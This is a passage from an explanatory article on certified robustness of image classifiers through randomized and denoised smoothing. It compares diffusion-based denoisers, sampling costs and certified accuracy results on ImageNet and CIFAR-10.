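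Ford and colleagues used the same formula, with μ equal to 1 − p, to estimate the distance to an ordinary classifier's nearest error, though a real error could be closer than the estimate. For the majority vote, the formula gives a distance within which there is no error.

The guarantee depends on taking a majority vote over many noisy copies. If σ is 0.25, p is 0.99 and the perturbation has a length of 0.5, at least 63% of the noisy copies keep their label, so the majority is still right. A system that classified only one noisy copy could be wrong in up to 37% of runs.

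### A denoiser in front of the classifier

Ordinary classifiers make many mistakes on very noisy images, which makes p small. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left an existing classifier f unchanged and put a Gaussian denoiser D in front of it, so the base classifier became f(D(x + η)).

The proof works for any base classifier, including a denoiser and classifier combined, so an attack can't use any weaknesses in the denoiser to change the vote within the certified radius. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defence added, which is the task it was trained for. Salman and colleagues stress that it doesn't have to remove the adversarial perturbation.

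Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 4% without a denoiser and 33% with one. It was still 31% with a denoiser trained using other classifiers, which treats the ResNet-50 as a black box. Training the whole classifier on noisy images gave 52% in the same comparison.

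Salman and colleagues also tried a loss that rewards the denoiser when the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one. This gave higher certified accuracy than training on pixel error, although the denoised images had strange artefacts. Liao and colleagues' output-guided denoiser had also given up some image fidelity for better classification, but without a guarantee.

Salman and colleagues also applied their method to four commercial image-recognition services, without access to the underlying models. In tests on 100 ImageNet images, with 100 noisy copies of each, denoising raised certified accuracy for all four services.

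### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used ready-made diffusion models as the denoisers. Smoothing produces x + ση, where η now has a standard deviation of 1, but a diffusion model expects √α·x + √(1 − α)·η. The two match after multiplying the noisy image by √α, if the diffusion model starts at the step where

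σ² = (1 − α)/α

with σ and the pixel values on the same scale. The model then estimates the clean image in a single step, and an ordinary classifier labels it.

For ImageNet, they used a large classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean images and drew 10,000 noisy copies of each test image:

| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
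| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

More noise extends the certified radius but lowers accuracy on clean images. At σ = 1.0, clean accuracy falls by almost 29 percentage points.

Diffusion models did better than earlier denoisers partly because they train on many noise levels. When Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 diffusion model only on noise with σ = 0.5, a classifier labelled 60.1% of the denoised images correctly at that noise level. Training on the full range of noise levels raised this to 72.3%.

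A single denoising step also gave better accuracy than the full random reverse process, which adds new detail that can belong to another class. A deterministic process with several steps was more accurate still. For one CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 1.0, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it required running the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy.

Some of the gain in certified accuracy came from the classifier rather than the denoiser. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 63.0% with a vision transformer also trained on a larger dataset, but 55.7% with a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10.

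### What the radius covers

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is

0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58

On a CIFAR-10 image, this radius allows a change of 148/255 to a single value, or about 15/255 to each of 100 values. If all 3,072 values change equally, each can change by only about 2.7/255. On a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the same radius allows a uniform change of only about 0.4/255.

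The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, three times the radius in this example. Liu and Wei's PGD perturbations, with an average norm of 1.08, also fall outside that radius. The classifier's answer may stay the same under such perturbations, but this isn't guaranteed.

Extending the radius to 1.74 without adding more noise is infeasible, because with σ = 0.25 the base classifier could make only about two errors per trillion noisy copies. With σ = 1.0, p = 0.96 is enough, but the classifier then has to recognise images in very heavy noise.

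Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. A 224 × 224 version of a 56 × 56 image has 16 pixels for each original one, and averaging each group of 16 cuts the noise to a quarter, so in principle σ and the radius could be four times as large. But changing every pixel value by a fixed amount also gives a perturbation with four times the ℓ2 norm at the higher resolution, so the larger radius would cover the same change per pixel as before.

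### The cost of sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower bound from n noisy copies. Researchers usually accept a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. At that level, the lower bound on p is at most 0.001^(1/n), even if all n copies get the same label. This limits the radius to about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and only 3.8σ with 100,000, which explains the zeros in the table above.

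Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies. Predicting a class without computing a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system abstained on 12% of test images because the vote was too close. An attacker can also force abstentions with perturbations slightly shorter than the certified radius.

A diffusion model makes each copy take longer to process. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) measured 3 minutes 52 seconds per ImageNet image for Carlini and colleagues' method with 10,000 copies. DensePure, which uses several denoising steps and a further vote, took up to 52 minutes. Lei and colleagues cut the time to 6 seconds by training a single network to label noisy images directly. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 62.6%, compared with 61.0% for the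 diffusion method. The diffusion method was tested with a smaller classifier than the one Carlini and colleagues used to reach 71.1%, so the speed-up is more convincing than the gain in accuracy.

Several papers from 2026 propose ways to reduce or avoid sampling. *RRISE* estimates the radius with a surrogate model, but the estimate guarantees nothing unless its error is bounded. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* treats the network as linear near each image and calculates the effect of the noise, which is almost ten times faster than sampling. It reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its table. However, changing every value in an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of about 96, far outside that radius. The linear approximation can also introduce an error that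 sampling avoids.

*LipNeXt* (2026) abandons smoothing and instead limits how quickly the network's output can change with its input, which gives a deterministic guarantee. The paper argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it requires many more noisy copies of each image. The second objection seems overstated, because when all copies agree, reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number needed for the same radius. A bigger drawback is that smoothing already requires running the network thousands of times per image.

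### Errors that the denoiser leaves behind

Smoothing makes the denoiser's task match its training, but the classifier behind it still receives unfamiliar images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace this to errors in the denoiser's noise estimate η̂. If the noisy image is x + ση, the single-step estimate of the clean image is

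x̂ = x + σ(η − η̂)

so any error in η̂ remains in the image, multiplied by σ. Covariate shift is the resulting difference between the classifier's inputs and its training images. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised images grew with σ, both in pixel values and on a measure of visual similarity.

Carlini and colleagues had already reduced the problem by training the classifier further on denoised images, which raised the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%. Hedayatnia and colleagues train on harder examples. They draw random noise, adjust it to raise the classifier's loss after denoising, and train the classifier on the resulting image while leaving the denoiser unchanged.

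The guarantee doesn't require the classifier to handle such unusual noise, because p depends on ordinary random draws. The extra training is useful only if it also improves accuracy on ordinary draws, which it did in most tests. Compared with training on ordinary denoised images, it raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.0% to 62.8% at a radius of 0.5 and from 42.8% to 46.6% at 1.0. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 68% to 74% at 0.5, but only from 39% to 40% at 2.0. The ImageNet test used 100 images, so each percentage point is one image.

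Some denoised images no longer show the original object. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue that training on these images teaches the classifier wrong associations. They train mainly on denoised images that the classifier still labels correctly, and update the selection during training. Their ImageNet classifier has less than a third as many parameters as Carlini and colleagues', and this training changes only 1% of its parameters. Certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 still rose from 29.5% to 39.4%.

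A separate denoiser may not even be necessary. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Masked Autoencoders Help Robust Classification*, first trained a network to reconstruct images after adding Gaussian noise and hiding three quarters of the patches. They then discarded the part that draws the reconstruction and trained the rest as a classifier for noisy images. The table compares the best reported certified accuracies on ImageNet at each radius:

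| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, no denoiser | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion denoiser | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, no separate denoiser | 73.6% | 64.6% | 41.5% |
| Jang and colleagues, selected denoised images | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% |
| Lei and colleagues, single network | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
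| Hedayatnia and colleagues, hardest noise | 74% | 64% | 40% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues describe their results as state of the art, but their ImageNet comparison includes only two versions of Carlini and colleagues' method. Wu and colleagues' 2022 model performs about as well. The classifiers also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each method.

Even a useless model can have respectable certified accuracy. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is certifiably robust at every radius, and recommends reading certified accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, such a classifier would score 10% at any radius. When Jang and colleagues left out a safeguard in their training, the resulting model came close to this, scoring 11.2% on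 clean images and 10.2% at a radius of 1.5.

On CIFAR-10, smoothing can now certify some images against the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With σ = 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues report 32.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75, just above the 1.74 needed, compared with 5.6% for the same method without extra training of the classifier. Their system classified 60.0% of clean images correctly. Lee and Kim's best adversarially trained classifier kept a higher accuracy of 66.0% under PGD, but that is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, whereas the 32.0% is a lower limit that holds against any attack within the budget, apart from the small chance of a sampling error.
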